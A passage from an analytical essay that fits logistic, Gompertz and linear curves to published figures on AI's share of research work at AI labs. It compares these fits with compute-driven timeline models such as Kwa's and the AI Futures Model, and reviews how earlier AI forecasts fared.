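To distinguish a delay from a ceiling, a forecaster would need to track AI's share of each kind of work separately over time. Suppose AI leads half of coding and about 5% of experiment design, and that the logit of its coding share rises by 2 a year. If design is following the same curve as coding, it is 18 months behind. If AI's share of design has a ceiling of 40%, it will at first grow almost as fast as it would on that curve, then fall below it.

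| Years from now | Design share with an 18-month delay | Design share with a 40% ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12% | 11% |
| 1 | 27% | 20% |
| 1.5 | 50% | 29% |
| 2 | 73% | 35% |
| 3 | 95% | 39% |

After six months, measurement error would hide the difference. After 18 months it would be obvious, provided the lab had kept the same tasks and the same definition of "leads". The forecaster could also measure how many months after coding design reaches each level. This gap is always 18 months with a pure delay, but with a 40% ceiling it grows from about 19 months at the 10% level to about 24 months at 30%, and design never reaches 40%.

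A growing gap could also mean that design is approaching 100% more slowly than coding. The logits of its share would then follow a straight but less steep line. If its share had a ceiling below 100%, the logits would flatten out. Distinguishing the two cases would take at least three readings, and more if the readings were noisy.

Anthropic could provide much of this data by breaking down its automation index by phase of research. OpenAI could report success rates for coding and design tasks that take people the same amount of time, since otherwise design might look harder only because its tasks are longer. It could also record why people intervene. If they mostly fix technical mistakes, better coding agents should need less help. But if people mostly change the direction of the work, AI's weak judgment is limiting how much coding it can do alone, and it may not take over the rest of coding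 until it gets better at design.

Repeated experiments would help too. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test newer models on more unpublished papers. Because the questions will change each time, they would need to give some of the new questions to older models, or to human researchers with the same deadline, to tell whether AI had improved or the questions had become easier.

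## What does a logistic curve predict when fitted to the labs' figures?

The share of AI research work that Claude leads at Anthropic rose from under 1% in February 2026 to about 26% in August. These two figures are enough to fit a logistic curve. The fits below are illustrative calculations from published figures, not forecasts by Anthropic or any other lab.

### From 1% to 26% in six months

Suppose the February share was exactly 1% and the ceiling is 100%. The logit of the share rose from −4.60 to −1.05 in six months, or about 0.59 a month. Extended from mid-August at that rate, the curve reaches 50% in early October 2026, 90% around the start of February 2027 and 99% around the start of June. The takeover time is 4.39/0.59, or about 7.4 months. The fastest of Fisher and Pry's 17 substitutions, from soap to detergent in Japan, took 8.25 years, about 13 times as long.

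The curve tracks tasks that Claude leads (AL4), not tasks it does alone (AL5), so people would still supervise and approve the work even at 99%. In September 2026, METR (2026) was uncertain but thought Anthropic's new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI R&D. This is compatible with the curve, which has Claude leading about 43% of the work at that point.

The forecast depends heavily on the February figure, and a lower figure means the curve predicts Claude will lead nearly everything sooner. "Under 1%" could mean 0.1%. In that case the logit rose by 0.98 a month, the takeover time is 4.5 months, and Claude reaches 90% in late November 2026, about two months sooner.

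The August figure matters somewhat less. If the Claude judge rated one in ten "collaborates" tasks too high, the true share was about 19%, and the curve reaches 90% in mid-March 2027 instead of early February. The dates of the readings within each month also matter. The takeover time would be 8.7 months if the readings were seven months apart and 6.2 months if they were five months apart.

A different ceiling gives a very different forecast. If Claude can only ever lead 40% of this work, it had already reached 65% of that ceiling in August, and growth was slowing. This curve also passes exactly through both readings, but it reaches 39% in December 2026 and barely rises after that.

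Changing the threshold can make a fit impossible. Claude was at "collaborates" or above for over 90% of the work in August, so by that standard the move from 10% to 90% is over. But IT之家 gives no February figure for that threshold, so the slope can't be calculated. The share of fully autonomous work was zero, which has no logit, and a share of zero never grows in the logistic equation.

### Other curves through the same points

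With its ceiling fixed, a logistic curve has two parameters, so it passes exactly through two readings even if the share doesn't grow logistically. Other two-parameter curves fit just as well. On a straight line, Claude's share grows by about 4.2 points a month and reaches 90% in late November 2027. A Gompertz curve, which did about as well as the logistic in Meade and Islam's test on telephones, puts the share at 90% in late August 2027 and 99% in August 2028.

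OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher that works under human supervision by March 2028. That sounds close to AI leading nearly all research tasks, although the index comes from a different company. The logistic curve reaches 99% nine months before OpenAI's date, and the Gompertz curve reaches it five months after. The two readings give no reason to prefer either curve.

| Curve | Oct. 2026 | Dec. 2026 | Feb. 2027 | Aug. 2027 |
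|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, 1% in February, ceiling 100% | 53% | 79% | 92% | over 99% |
| Logistic, 0.1% in February, ceiling 100% | 71% | 95% | 99% | over 99% |
| Logistic, 1% in February, ceiling 70% | 47% | 61% | 67% | 70% |
| Logistic, 1% in February, ceiling 40% | 35% | 39% | 40% | 40% |
| Gompertz, 1% in February, ceiling 100% | 41% | 55% | 67% | 89% |

### How fast have similar measures risen?

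When a new energy source had too little history, Marchetti and Nakicenovic often borrowed a slope from earlier substitutions in the same energy system. A forecaster could similarly borrow a slope from other measures of AI's progress.

Anthropic describes two benchmarks on which models are close to the maximum score. On SWE-bench, where a model must fix a reported bug in a real codebase, scores rose from the low single digits to near 100% in two years. On CORE-Bench, where a model must reproduce published results using the paper's code and data, scores rose from roughly 20% to near 100% in 15 months.

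The Remote Labor Index, a third measure, tests whether AI can complete whole freelance projects. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the best result rose from 2.5% to 15.8% in under eight months. Part of the gain may have come from better software for running the models.

| Measure | Change | Months | Rise in logit per month | Takeover time (months) |
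|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research work Claude leads | 1% to 26% | 6 | 0.59 | 7.4 |
| Merged code Claude writes | 3% to 80% | 15 | 0.32 | 13.6 |
| CORE-Bench | 20% to 95% | 15 | 0.29 | 15 |
| SWE-bench | 3% to 95% | 24 | 0.27 | 16 |
| Remote Labor Index | 2.5% to 15.8% | under 8 | at least 0.25 | at most 18 |

Some endpoints are guesses, with 3% standing for "low single digits" and 95% for "near 100%". Using 90% or 99% instead of 95% would put the slopes for the two benchmarks between 0.24 and 0.40. Even so, the automation index rose much faster than the others, except perhaps the Remote Labor Index, whose slope is a minimum.

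If Claude's share grew from 26% with a logistic slope of 0.3 a month instead of 0.59, it would reach 50% around the end of November 2026, 90% in July 2027 and 99% in March 2028. This is probably a better central guess than the curve through the two index readings, because it doesn't depend on what "under 1%" meant. But the benchmarks and the Remote Labor Index measure what models can do in a test, not how much work a lab hands over to them, and the code series covers only one kind of work. The borrowed slope also doesn't help determine the curve's ceiling.

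### A hindcast on code

The code series has a third figure, which allows a small test of a curve fitted to the first two. Claude's share of Anthropic's merged code was about 3% before February 2025 and 80% in May 2026. If the 3% is dated to February, the logistic curve through both points has a slope of 0.32 a month and predicts a share of about 94% in September 2026. Anthropic reported in its securities filing that the share that month was over 90%, which agrees with the prediction.

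But it was very hard for the prediction to fail. Starting from 1% instead of 3% gives 95%, and starting from 5% gives 93%. A logistic curve with a ceiling of 95% gives 91%, and a straight line gives 100%. Claude's share would still have reached 90% if growth on the logit scale had slowed by more than a third after May.

The September figure may also use a broader definition of code than the May one, in which case it might not show any growth since May.

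A reading from the middle of the substitution would have been a much better test, because curves that start and end in the same places differ most in between. For September 2025, the logistic curve through the two endpoints gives 23%, while a Gompertz curve gives 38%. For September 2026, the logistic curve gives 94% and the Gompertz curve gives 90%. Anthropic could make the code series far more useful by publishing its monthly figures for 2025, using one definition throughout.

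### How a threshold can produce an S-curve

An invented example shows how much of the index's rapid rise could come from counting a task only once it reaches AL4.

Suppose the percentage of the work Claude does varies from task to task, following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 8 percentage points. Suppose also that the judge rates a task AL4 if Claude does at least 75% of it, and that Claude's average share rises by about 13.5 percentage points every six months.

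| | Claude's average contribution | Work left for people | Tasks at AL4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | 56% | 44% | 1% |
| August 2026 | 70% | 30% | 26% |
| February 2027 | 83% | 17% | 85% |

In this example, the share of tasks at AL4 rises 26-fold between February and August, while the work left for people falls by less than a third. The share follows an S-curve very close to a logistic one, even though Claude improves at a constant rate and nobody imitates anybody. The curve is steep in the middle because that is when most tasks cross the threshold.

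The slope of such a curve depends on both how much the tasks vary and how fast Claude improves. With a standard deviation of 16 points, the same monthly improvement would take twice as long to raise the share from 10% to 90%. A slope of 0.59 a month could therefore mean that Claude improved very quickly, or that many of Anthropic's tasks were bunched just below AL4.

Requiring AI to finish a whole project can have a similar effect. If a freelance project has ten steps and AI must get every one right, raising its success rate on each step from 69% to 83% raises the share of projects it finishes from 2.5% to about 16%. This assumes that the steps are equally hard and that failures are independent, which won't be exactly true of real projects.

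Measures like these can also jump when a new model comes out. On the Remote Labor Index, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 8.3% and Claude Fable 5 scored 15.8%, and that one step made up more than half of the total rise. A forecaster who took the last reading just before Fable 5 would have calculated a much lower slope than one who took it just after.

Anthropic could show how much of the index's rise comes from the threshold by publishing the share of work at every automation level in both February and August. If much of the work was at AL1 or AL2 in February, Claude's role must have changed a great deal. Records of the hours people spent on the same tasks would be even better evidence.

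### A perfect curve without any replacement

A measure can follow a logistic curve even if AI replaces no one. Until June 2026, agents at OpenAI ran for fewer hours than people worked, but by mid-August they ran for 3.1 times as many. Their share of the combined hours rose from at most 50% to 76%. The logit of that share is the natural logarithm of the ratio of agent hours to human hours. It rose by at least 1.13 in two and a half months, or about 0.45 a month. At that rate, the agents' share would reach 90% in late October.

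Suppose people keep working the same hours while agents' hours grow by 57% a month, which corresponds to that slope. The agents' share of the combined hours will follow a logistic curve toward 100%, even though agents replace no human hours. A good fit would confirm that agent use was growing exponentially, but a forecaster would need separate evidence that people had stopped doing some of the work.

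### What a frozen task list leaves out

Anthropic's index partly avoids this problem by using a fixed set of task categories from July 2026. But a forecast based on those categories covers the work Anthropic was doing that month, not the work it will do later. A commenter on Redwood Research's blog objected that "fraction of work done by AIs" ignores how AI changes what a company works on.

Suppose the July 2026 tasks took 100 hours, and at a later reading Claude leads 90 of those hours. By then the lab has added 50 hours of new work, such as checking the results of many more experiments, and Claude leads only 10 of them. Claude therefore leads 90% of the frozen list but 67% of the lab's current work. If the new work were mostly routine jobs for agents and Claude led 48 of the 50 hours, it would lead 92% of the current work.

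A frozen list can therefore make automation look more or less complete than it is. Tasks that no longer exist can also keep their weight in the total. If the lab stops writing memos, for instance, the judge must either drop the category, which changes the denominator, or guess who would have written them.

Statistical agencies face a similar problem with price indexes, because what shoppers buy changes. One solution is to measure the old and new lists of goods side by side for a period before switching. Anthropic could do the same with its own list once a year. If AI's share was 90% on the old list and 67% on the new one, a forecaster would know that the 23-point drop came from the change of list.

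### What the next reading could test

The next reading of the index will be the first that can test these curves. EconoTimes' *Claude Rated “Lead” for 26% of Anthropic R&D Work; None Fully Autonomous* (2026) still cited the August figures in mid-October, and Anthropic does not appear to have published newer ones since.

If Claude's share is measured at about 40% in December 2026, that would be strong evidence against the basic curve, which predicts 79%. It would be consistent with a ceiling of 40%, but also with slower growth toward a much higher ceiling. Linear growth, for example, would put the share at about 43% that month.

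A forecaster could use a third reading to calculate the ceiling instead of assuming it, but the result would be unreliable. The February 2026 share was so small that a logistic curve through three readings six months apart would put the ceiling barely above the latest reading, unless that reading was already close to 100%. A reading of 50% in February 2027 would give a ceiling of 51%, and 60% would give 62%. Van den Bulte and Lilien found the same error in their fits.

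If the February 2027 reading is 67%, a logistic curve with a ceiling of 70% and a Gompertz curve with a ceiling of 100% would both pass almost exactly through all three points. The logistic curve predicts that Claude will lead 70% of the work that August, while the Gompertz curve predicts 89%. The forecaster would need a fourth reading to tell whether automation was stalling.

The ratings would also have to be comparable. In *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개*, a Korean summary of the index, Park (2026) says outside verification would require a common method and checks on the Claude judge by third parties or another company's model.

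Deliberate decisions could also make AI's share depart from the curve. Anthropic expects its figures to shift if AI companies coordinate to slow development, as its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed. A low reading during such a slowdown would not show that AI had reached a technical ceiling. But a forecaster could blame any miss on a slowdown, so before the next reading comes out, they should write down the predicted share, how large an error would count as a failure, and which policy changes would void the test.

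## How do AI timeline models use the logistic curve?

The curves fitted to Anthropic's index depend only on the date, so they would predict the same rise in automation even if AI labs stopped buying chips. Some AI timeline models, which forecast when AI will reach particular abilities, avoid this problem by making AI's share of research work depend on effective compute. They forecast effective compute separately.

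### From calendar time to effective compute

In Fisher and Pry's model, the logit of the new technology's share rises by the same amount every year. In a compute-driven model, it rises by the same amount each time effective compute grows by a given factor, so the share is a logistic function of the logarithm of effective compute rather than of time.

Models that base the logistic curve on time and models that base it on effective compute give the same curve if effective compute grows exponentially. Suppose the logit of the share rises by 0.35 whenever effective compute grows by a factor of *e* (about 2.72). If effective compute grows 13-fold a year, its natural logarithm rises by 2.56 a year, so the logit rises by 0.90 a year and the share follows an ordinary Fisher-Pry curve. If a chip shortage cut growth to sixfold a year, the logit would rise by only 0.63 a year. A forecaster who had fitted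 the curve to dates alone would notice the slowdown only after the share had fallen below the forecast.

Compute-driven models also include feedback. When AI does more of the research, a lab finds better algorithms sooner. That raises effective compute, which lets AI do even more. In these models, the slope equivalent to Fisher and Pry's constant *r* can change as automation proceeds.

Two early models of this kind were Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model and Epoch AI's GATE. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Brendan Halstead and Alex Kastner, explains that both models divided research into many tasks and estimated how much effective compute would have to grow between AI automating 20% of them and automating all of them. With Davidson's original settings, the Full Takeoff Model predicted that AI able to do almost everything people can would arrive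 in 2040. Computing power and algorithms then improved faster than Davidson expected, and with newer data the same model gives dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s. Poor estimates of the inputs can thus move a forecast by about ten years even if the automation curve stays the same.

### Kwa's two equations

In February 2026 Thomas Kwa of METR published a deliberately simple model that took about 15 hours to build and write up. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* sets out its two equations. The first gives the speed at which algorithms improve:

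*S*′ = (*L*/(1 − *f*))^*α* · *C*^*ζ* · *S*^(1 − *β*).

*S* is software efficiency, the factor by which better algorithms multiply the value of each unit of computation, and *S*′ is its rate of increase. *L* is human labor, *C* is computing power and *f* is the automation share. The product of the first two terms is the lab's research output, in a form economists call a Cobb-Douglas function. The exponents *α* and *ζ* determine how much output rises with extra labor and computing power. The last term represents how further improvements become harder to find as software gets better, and *β* determines how much harder.

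Kwa divides labor by 1 − *f* because people work only on the tasks that AI has not automated. When AI does half the tasks, each remaining task gets twice as much human labor. Kwa assumes that AI does its tasks so quickly that they never delay the rest, which is Amdahl's law with an unlimited speedup of the automated part.

The second equation turns effective compute into automation:

*f* = *σ*(*v* · (ln(*C* · *S*) − ln *E_hac*)).

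*C* · *S* is the effective compute of the best AI, and *E_hac* is the effective compute at which AI can automate half of all AI R&D tasks. *σ* is the logistic function, *σ*(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)), so the expression inside the outer brackets is the logit of *f*. The "automation velocity", *v*, is how much the logit rises each time effective compute grows by a factor of *e*. Effective compute has to grow by a factor of e^(1/*v*) to raise the logit by 1, which would take AI from automating 50% of the tasks to 73%.

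| Quantity | Kwa's assumption |
|---|---|
| Software efficiency, *S* | Growing fivefold a year in January 2026 |
| Computing power, *C* | Grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029; yearly growth then falls from twofold in 2030 to 1.25-fold in 2058 |
| Human labor, *L* | Doubles every year until 2029, then grows 10% a year |
| Automation share, *f* | 25% to 50% in January 2026, which also fixes *E_hac* |
| Labor's part of the returns, *α*/(*α* + *ζ*) | 0.12 to 0.35 |
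| Combined returns, *α* + *ζ* | 0.8 to 1 |
| Difficulty of further improvement, *β* | 0.3 to 1 |
| Slowness of automation, 1/*v* | 1.5 to 4.2 |

Kwa calls these values "basically educated guesses", taken from other timeline models and from asking around. The simulations draw each parameter at random from its range, with values near the ends less likely. In the median simulation, AI has automated more than 99% of AI R&D by mid-2032 or late 2032 (the note gives both dates). In most simulations, research output rises between 300-fold and 3,000-fold by 2035.

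### Why a logistic, and how strong is the feedback?

Kwa uses a logistic curve partly because it is the simplest way to turn a number of any size into a share between 0 and 1. Kwa's other reason is that it fits an intuition that once AI does more than half of the research, each further step in capability should automate a constant fraction of the work people still do. With 1/*v* in the middle of its range, every tenfold increase in effective compute would eventually cut the remaining human share by a bit more than half.

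That intuition isn't specific to the logistic, since the remaining share also shrinks by a constant fraction each period near the top of a Gompertz curve. The intuition also applies only to the upper half of the curve, while Kwa's forecast starts in the lower half.

A better justification is that tasks differ in how capable AI must be to do them. If most research tasks need a middling level of effective compute and fewer need very little or a great deal, AI's share will follow an S-curve as effective compute grows. *v* then measures how similar the tasks are in difficulty. If they are all about equally hard, AI takes over most of them within a narrow range of effective compute. Whether the curve is exactly logistic depends on how difficulty varies among the tasks, which nobody has measured.

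The feedback from automation is weaker than it might appear. Dividing the first equation by *S* gives the growth rate of software efficiency, and the model determines how quickly that rate itself changes. With every parameter in the middle of its range, the yearly change in its logarithm in January 2026 is

0.21 × (0.69 + 0.34) + 0.69 × 0.96 − 0.65 × 1.61 ≈ −0.17.

The 0.69 in brackets comes from hiring, the 0.34 from automation, the 0.96 from extra computing power, and the 1.61 from software efficiency growing fivefold a year, which makes the next improvement harder to find. The growth rate is therefore falling by about 16% a year. Automation slows this decline, which would be about 21% a year if AI's share stayed constant.

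This happens because the exponent on labor, *α*, is small, at 0.21. When AI does 99% of the tasks, people can put 100 times as much labor into each remaining one, but that multiplies research output by only about 2.6.

### What the sensitivity analysis covers

Kwa varied one parameter at a time, drawing the others at random, and recorded the median year in which AI reached 99%. Only *β* and *v* made much difference. A *β* of 0.9, near the top of its range, still gives 2034. Slow automation delays the median until 2036 only if 1/*v* is above 3.6, meaning effective compute must grow 37-fold to raise AI's share of the tasks from 50% to 73%. The split between labor and computing power matters little because both are growing quickly.

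From this and other variations, Kwa concludes that any reasonable timeline model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036, unless progress stalls or people deliberately slow it down. But the analysis varies the numbers in the equations while keeping the same curve shape. It also keeps the ceiling at 100%, so it cannot show what would happen if AI levelled off at 70%, for example because it never became good at choosing research directions.

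Comparing the model with data from before 2026 would be a better test. METR's note calls this kind of backtest "likely not feasible" because the model is mainly about automation, and there was very little of it before 2025.

A forecaster can still extend the curve backward as a rough check. If AI's share of the work was 37.5% in January 2026 (the middle of Kwa's range), 1/*v* is also in the middle of its range, and effective compute was already growing 13-fold a year, then AI was doing about 20% of the work in January 2025 and 9% in January 2024. That seems too high if automation was minimal before 2025. With the fastest automation in Kwa's range and a share of 25% in January 2026, the share in January 2025 is 6%, which is easier to believe. The record of past automation is vague, but it fits a steeper curve better than the one Kwa's middle values produce.

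### Is the model too slow, or does it measure something else?

Kwa assumes that software and computing power together increase effective compute 13-fold a year (5 × 2.6). Before any feedback, the logit of AI's share then rises by 2.56 · *v* a year. For the slowest automation in Kwa's range, it rises by about 0.6 a year and takeover takes 7.2 years. For the fastest, it rises by about 1.7 a year and takeover takes 2.6 years. On the curve through the two readings of Anthropic's index, the logit rises by about 7.1 a year.

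Small changes to the parameters will not close this gap. To match the index at 13-fold growth, 1/*v* would have to be 0.36, meaning that a 44% increase in effective compute would take AI from half the tasks to 73%. With the fastest automation in Kwa's range, effective compute would have to grow about 42,000-fold a year to match the index.

The two shares are different quantities, as their starting values show. Kwa puts AI's share at 25% to 50% in January 2026, whereas Anthropic's index was under 1% in February. Kwa guessed that AI made researchers 1.33 to 2 times as productive, then used Amdahl's law, rather than a count of tasks, to work out what share of the work AI must be doing. If AI does 60% of a task and a person does the rest, Kwa's share rises but the share of tasks that AI leads does not.

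The invented example of tasks crossing a threshold shows how both slopes could be right. In that example, the share of tasks Claude led rose as fast as the index did, but the logit of Claude's average contribution to each task rose by only 1.2 a year, well within Kwa's range.

Kwa's equation also describes what AI *can* automate, and the model assumes that labs hand over each task as soon as AI can do it. Anthropic's index measures how staff actually work. If staff in February had not yet learned to use what Claude could already do, some of the rise to 26% came from staff catching up. Once they caught up, the index would rise only as fast as Claude's abilities improve.

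There is also some evidence that the model is too slow. The logit of Claude's share of merged code rose by about 3.8 a year, and the logits of scores on SWE-bench and CORE-Bench rose by 3.2 to 3.5 a year. These rates are all at least 1.9 times the top of Kwa's range. They don't refute the range, because code is only one part of research, and benchmark scores should rise faster than AI's share of research as a whole because a benchmark's tasks are more alike. But they make the upper end of the range more plausible than the lower end. At the top of the range, AI's share would grow from 37.5% in January 2026 to 99% around the end of 2028, even without feedback.

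Different definitions probably explain most of the gap between the model and the index. In the same month, the same lab could be at 50% on Kwa's automation share and 26% on the index. A forecaster who used either number in an equation built for the other would get a meaningless date.

### A curve that passes 100%

Kwa's 8-parameter model is a simplified version of the AI Futures Model, which has 33 parameters. Kokotajlo, Lifland and their coauthors at the AI Futures Project released the larger model in December 2025. The same forecasting group published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress. The AI Futures Model first forecasts when AI will fully automate coding, then when it will match the best human researchers in "research taste" (choosing directions, selecting experiments and learning from them), and finally how fast it will improve after that.

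In the coding stage, the logistic curve gives the share of coding tasks that AI can do at each level of effective compute. By default it levels off at 105%. Although a share above 100% is meaningless, the higher ceiling makes the curve cross 100% at a definite level of effective compute, whereas Kwa's curve approaches 100% without reaching it. The AI Futures Project argues that a ceiling of exactly 100% would mean people always remained better at some important coding tasks, which it considers unrealistic. Kwa finds 105% somewhat arbitrary.

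Raising the curve's ceiling from 100% to 105% makes little difference at first but a lot at the end. When AI is doing a tenth of the coding, two otherwise identical curves with these ceilings differ by half a percentage point. When the higher curve crosses 100%, the other has reached about 95%. Under Amdahl's law, people doing the last 5% of coding would limit the speedup to about 21-fold, but there would be no such limit if AI did everything.

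To place the curve, the model needs the effective compute at which AI can do all the coding. The December version extends the trend in METR's time horizons, uses a guess for the horizon an AI would need to replace a company's programmers, and converts that horizon into effective compute.

Nobody knows what time horizon AI needs to fully automate coding. Measured by the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, Kokotajlo's later estimate is one year of human work and Lifland's is 125 years. The AI Futures Project calculates that switching from Kokotajlo's estimate to Lifland's moves the forecast for full coding automation only from October 2028 to December 2029. The effect is small because the model assumes that each doubling of the horizon is easier than the last. Kokotajlo and Lifland favor this assumption because an AI that beats people at tasks of every length would have an infinite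 horizon, which steady doubling never reaches.

The forecast is very sensitive to how much easier each doubling of the time horizon is than the last. Kwa found that changing this parameter could move the date of full coding automation from 2028 to 2049, and left time horizons out of the simpler model for that reason. With Kokotajlo's other settings unchanged, assuming that every doubling takes the same time delays full coding automation by five years, to 2034. If those doublings take four months each, as they had recently, automation is delayed only to 2030.

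### How the forecast moved in 2026

The main milestone in these forecasts is the Automated Coder. AI reaches it when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In December 2025, Kokotajlo's median date was around the start of 2030 and Lifland's was in 2032. Lifland gave a 10% chance that it would arrive by mid-2027 and a 10% chance that it would arrive after 2085.

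Three months later, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gave much earlier medians, mid-2028 for Kokotajlo and mid-2030 for Lifland. Horizons had kept growing fast in METR's updated data, so Kokotajlo cut the estimated doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut it to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the required horizon from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

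In August 2026, the AI Futures Project added two more ways to place the curve, one based on AI companies' revenue and the other on coding uplift. All three methods gave similar dates, and the overall forecasts moved slightly earlier. Halstead put the chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 at 60%. These forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development.

The simplest version of the uplift method assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. This is the Fisher-Pry model in another form. In Kwa's model, uplift equals 1/(1 − *f*), so

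uplift − 1 = *f*/(1 − *f*).

The logarithm of the right-hand side is the logit of *f*, so if uplift minus one doubles at regular intervals, the logit rises in a straight line and AI's share follows a logistic curve.

Kokotajlo's median estimates can therefore be read as a substitution forecast. An uplift of 2 corresponds to AI doing 50% of the coding, and the uplift of 20 that Kokotajlo associates with an Automated Coder corresponds to 95%. Uplift minus one must double about 4.2 times to grow from 1 to 19. At five months per doubling, this takes 21 months and ends in May 2028. The logit rises by about 1.7 a year, which matches the top of Kwa's range.

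Anthropic's staff surveys suggest an even steeper curve. The coding uplift that staff reported rose from 1.25 with one model to 4 with a newer one in seven months, so uplift minus one doubled about every two months. The AI Futures Project lengthened the doubling time to 3.5 months, which gives a slope of 2.4 a year, because the second model was unusually good for its date. But the 1.25 is a median among heavy users of Claude Code and the 4 is a geometric mean, so the two may not be comparable. Staff may also overestimate how much AI helps them. Kokotajlo used a doubling time of five months, partly in deference to colleagues who thought progress was slower.

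### How steep is the curve for other kinds of work?

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), a study of ordinary jobs, gives a very different picture from the code and survey figures. It draws on more than 17,000 ratings of AI's work on over 3,000 tasks from the O*NET database, all of which AI could at least partly do as text. People with experience of each job judged whether a manager would accept the result as minimally sufficient without edits.

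If AI progress is a crashing wave, success falls steeply as tasks get longer. As models improve, they quickly go from failing almost all tasks of a given length to completing almost all of them. If progress is a rising tide, length matters less and success improves gradually on tasks of every length. METR's results on software tasks look like a wave, but Mertens and colleagues found a tide. In their results, making a task ten times as long lowered the logit of the success rate by only 0.31, enough to reduce a 60% success rate to about 52%.

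When the curve is flat, time horizons can grow very quickly while success rates barely change. Mertens and colleagues estimated that the length of task AI can complete at a given success rate doubled every 3.8 months, close to METR's latest figure for software. At that pace, the length grows nearly tenfold in a year. If a tenfold difference in task length changes the success rate by only 0.31 on the logit scale, a year of growth raises the success rate on a typical task from 60% to just 67%. On a much steeper curve, where the change was 2, the success rate would rise to about 91%.

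The measured improvement was somewhat faster than this calculation implies. On tasks that take a person three to four hours, success rose from about 50% in the second quarter of 2024 to about 65% in the third quarter of 2025, a gain of about 0.5 a year on the logit scale. At that pace, success would reach 91% in early 2029 and 99% in 2033. Mertens and colleagues similarly expect average success rates of 80% to 95% by 2029 if recent progress continues, and several more years before AI is nearly perfect.

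| Measure | Rise in logit per year | Takeover time |
|---|---|---|
| Success on three- to four-hour job tasks, Mertens and colleagues | 0.5 | 8.9 years |
| Kwa's automation share, before feedback | 0.6 to 1.7 | 2.6 to 7.2 years |
| Coding uplift, Kokotajlo's estimate | 1.7 | 2.6 years |
| Coding uplift, adjusted Anthropic surveys | 2.4 | 1.8 years |
| Merged code that Claude writes | 3.8 | 1.1 years |
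| Research work that Claude leads | 7.1 | 0.6 years |

The slowest measure covers the widest variety of work, as we would expect if *v* depends on how alike the tasks are. AI research is less varied than the whole economy but more varied than programming, so its curve probably lies between the first row and the fifth. The last row doesn't fit this pattern, because it covers a lab's research as a whole but rises almost twice as fast as the share of code. This is further reason to think much of its slope comes from counting a task only when AI leads it.

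Success could still fall more steeply with task length in AI research than the job study suggests. The ratings only cover models up to 2025, and the slope varied a lot between groups of occupations. In about a quarter of the groups, success clearly fell as tasks got longer, by up to 0.93 for each tenfold increase in length. In the rest, Mertens and colleagues could not distinguish the slope from zero. Within an AI lab, success may fall steeply with task length for coding but only gradually for choosing experiments. A single *v* for all of AI R&D would then be too low for coding and too high for the rest.

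One result supports the compute-driven models. Newer AI models outperformed older ones by about the same amount on the logit scale, regardless of task length. In Kwa's equation, progress likewise adds to the logit at a steady rate.

### How have earlier AI forecasts fared?

The numbers in these models are mostly forecasters' judgments, and forecasters have recently underestimated AI progress. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) scored 18 months of predictions. Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress the most, as did the public. AI experts did better but still predicted slower progress than occurred. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months usually took 6 to 18 months.

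Most forecasters on one panel expected AI to reach an 80% time horizon of three hours by the end of 2026, and it did so in April. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a famous open mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. AI appears to have solved one of those in September 2026, though mathematicians have not yet formally validated the result. Todd, who was more optimistic than most, had forecast a score of 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. AI passed that score in 2025 and had reached 94% by September 2026.

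A logistic curve would not necessarily have done better on FrontierMath, because its forecast could have been fairly good or bad depending on whether the forecaster counted OpenAI's new o3 model. The best score at the end of 2025 was 40.7%. The best score a year earlier was 24% with o3 and 2% without it. A curve through 24% and 40.7% predicts 54% for September 2026, while one that starts from 2% predicts 89%.

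Todd blames two mistakes for the low forecasts. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so Todd's forecasts often fell halfway between the fast and slow trends. Todd had also not fully appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% is about as much progress as one from 10% to 20%. Plotting scores on a logit scale corrects the second mistake but doesn't help with the first.

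AI progress in 2026 outran longer-range forecasts, but forecasts made one year ahead for 2025 did well. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecasts for 2025 were about right on FrontierMath and on RE-Bench, a test of AI research engineering. The main exception was Cybench, a test of hacking, where AI scored 82% and the median forecast was 62%.

Individual forecasters have revised their estimates both up and down. For example, at the start of 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research gave a 25% chance that AI could fully automate AI R&D by the start of 2029. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) lowered this to about 15%, because progress that year had been steady rather than dramatic. In 2026, Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* raised it to a little under 30%.

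The AI Futures Project's forecasts have depended heavily on the structure of its models. Its December 2025 model put full coding automation about three to five years later than the model published with *AI 2027* in April. The *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* attributes more of this shift to better modeling than to new evidence. About two years of it came from reducing the effect of partial automation on research speed, since the old model had ignored diminishing returns and contained a bug. The group estimates that real progress has run at 70% to 90% of the pace in *AI 2027*, so the original scenario looks more accurate than the revised forecast suggested.

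Forecasts of AI's effects on work have held up better than forecasts of its abilities. Most forecasters expected no large effect on employment or GDP by now, and Todd finds none. They also expected people to use AI for 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%. Kwa's model includes no delay between AI gaining an ability and labs using it, so it could predict that use too early even if AI's abilities improve faster than it predicts.

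## Do measures of research speed agree with the automation figures?

If AI does much of the work in a lab, research there should go faster, so estimates of research speed can be used to check the automation share. Some of these estimates don't depend on anyone rating whether a human or an AI led a task. But they measure uplift, or how much AI speeds up research, which a forecaster has to convert into a share before comparing it with the automation figures.

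### From uplift to share

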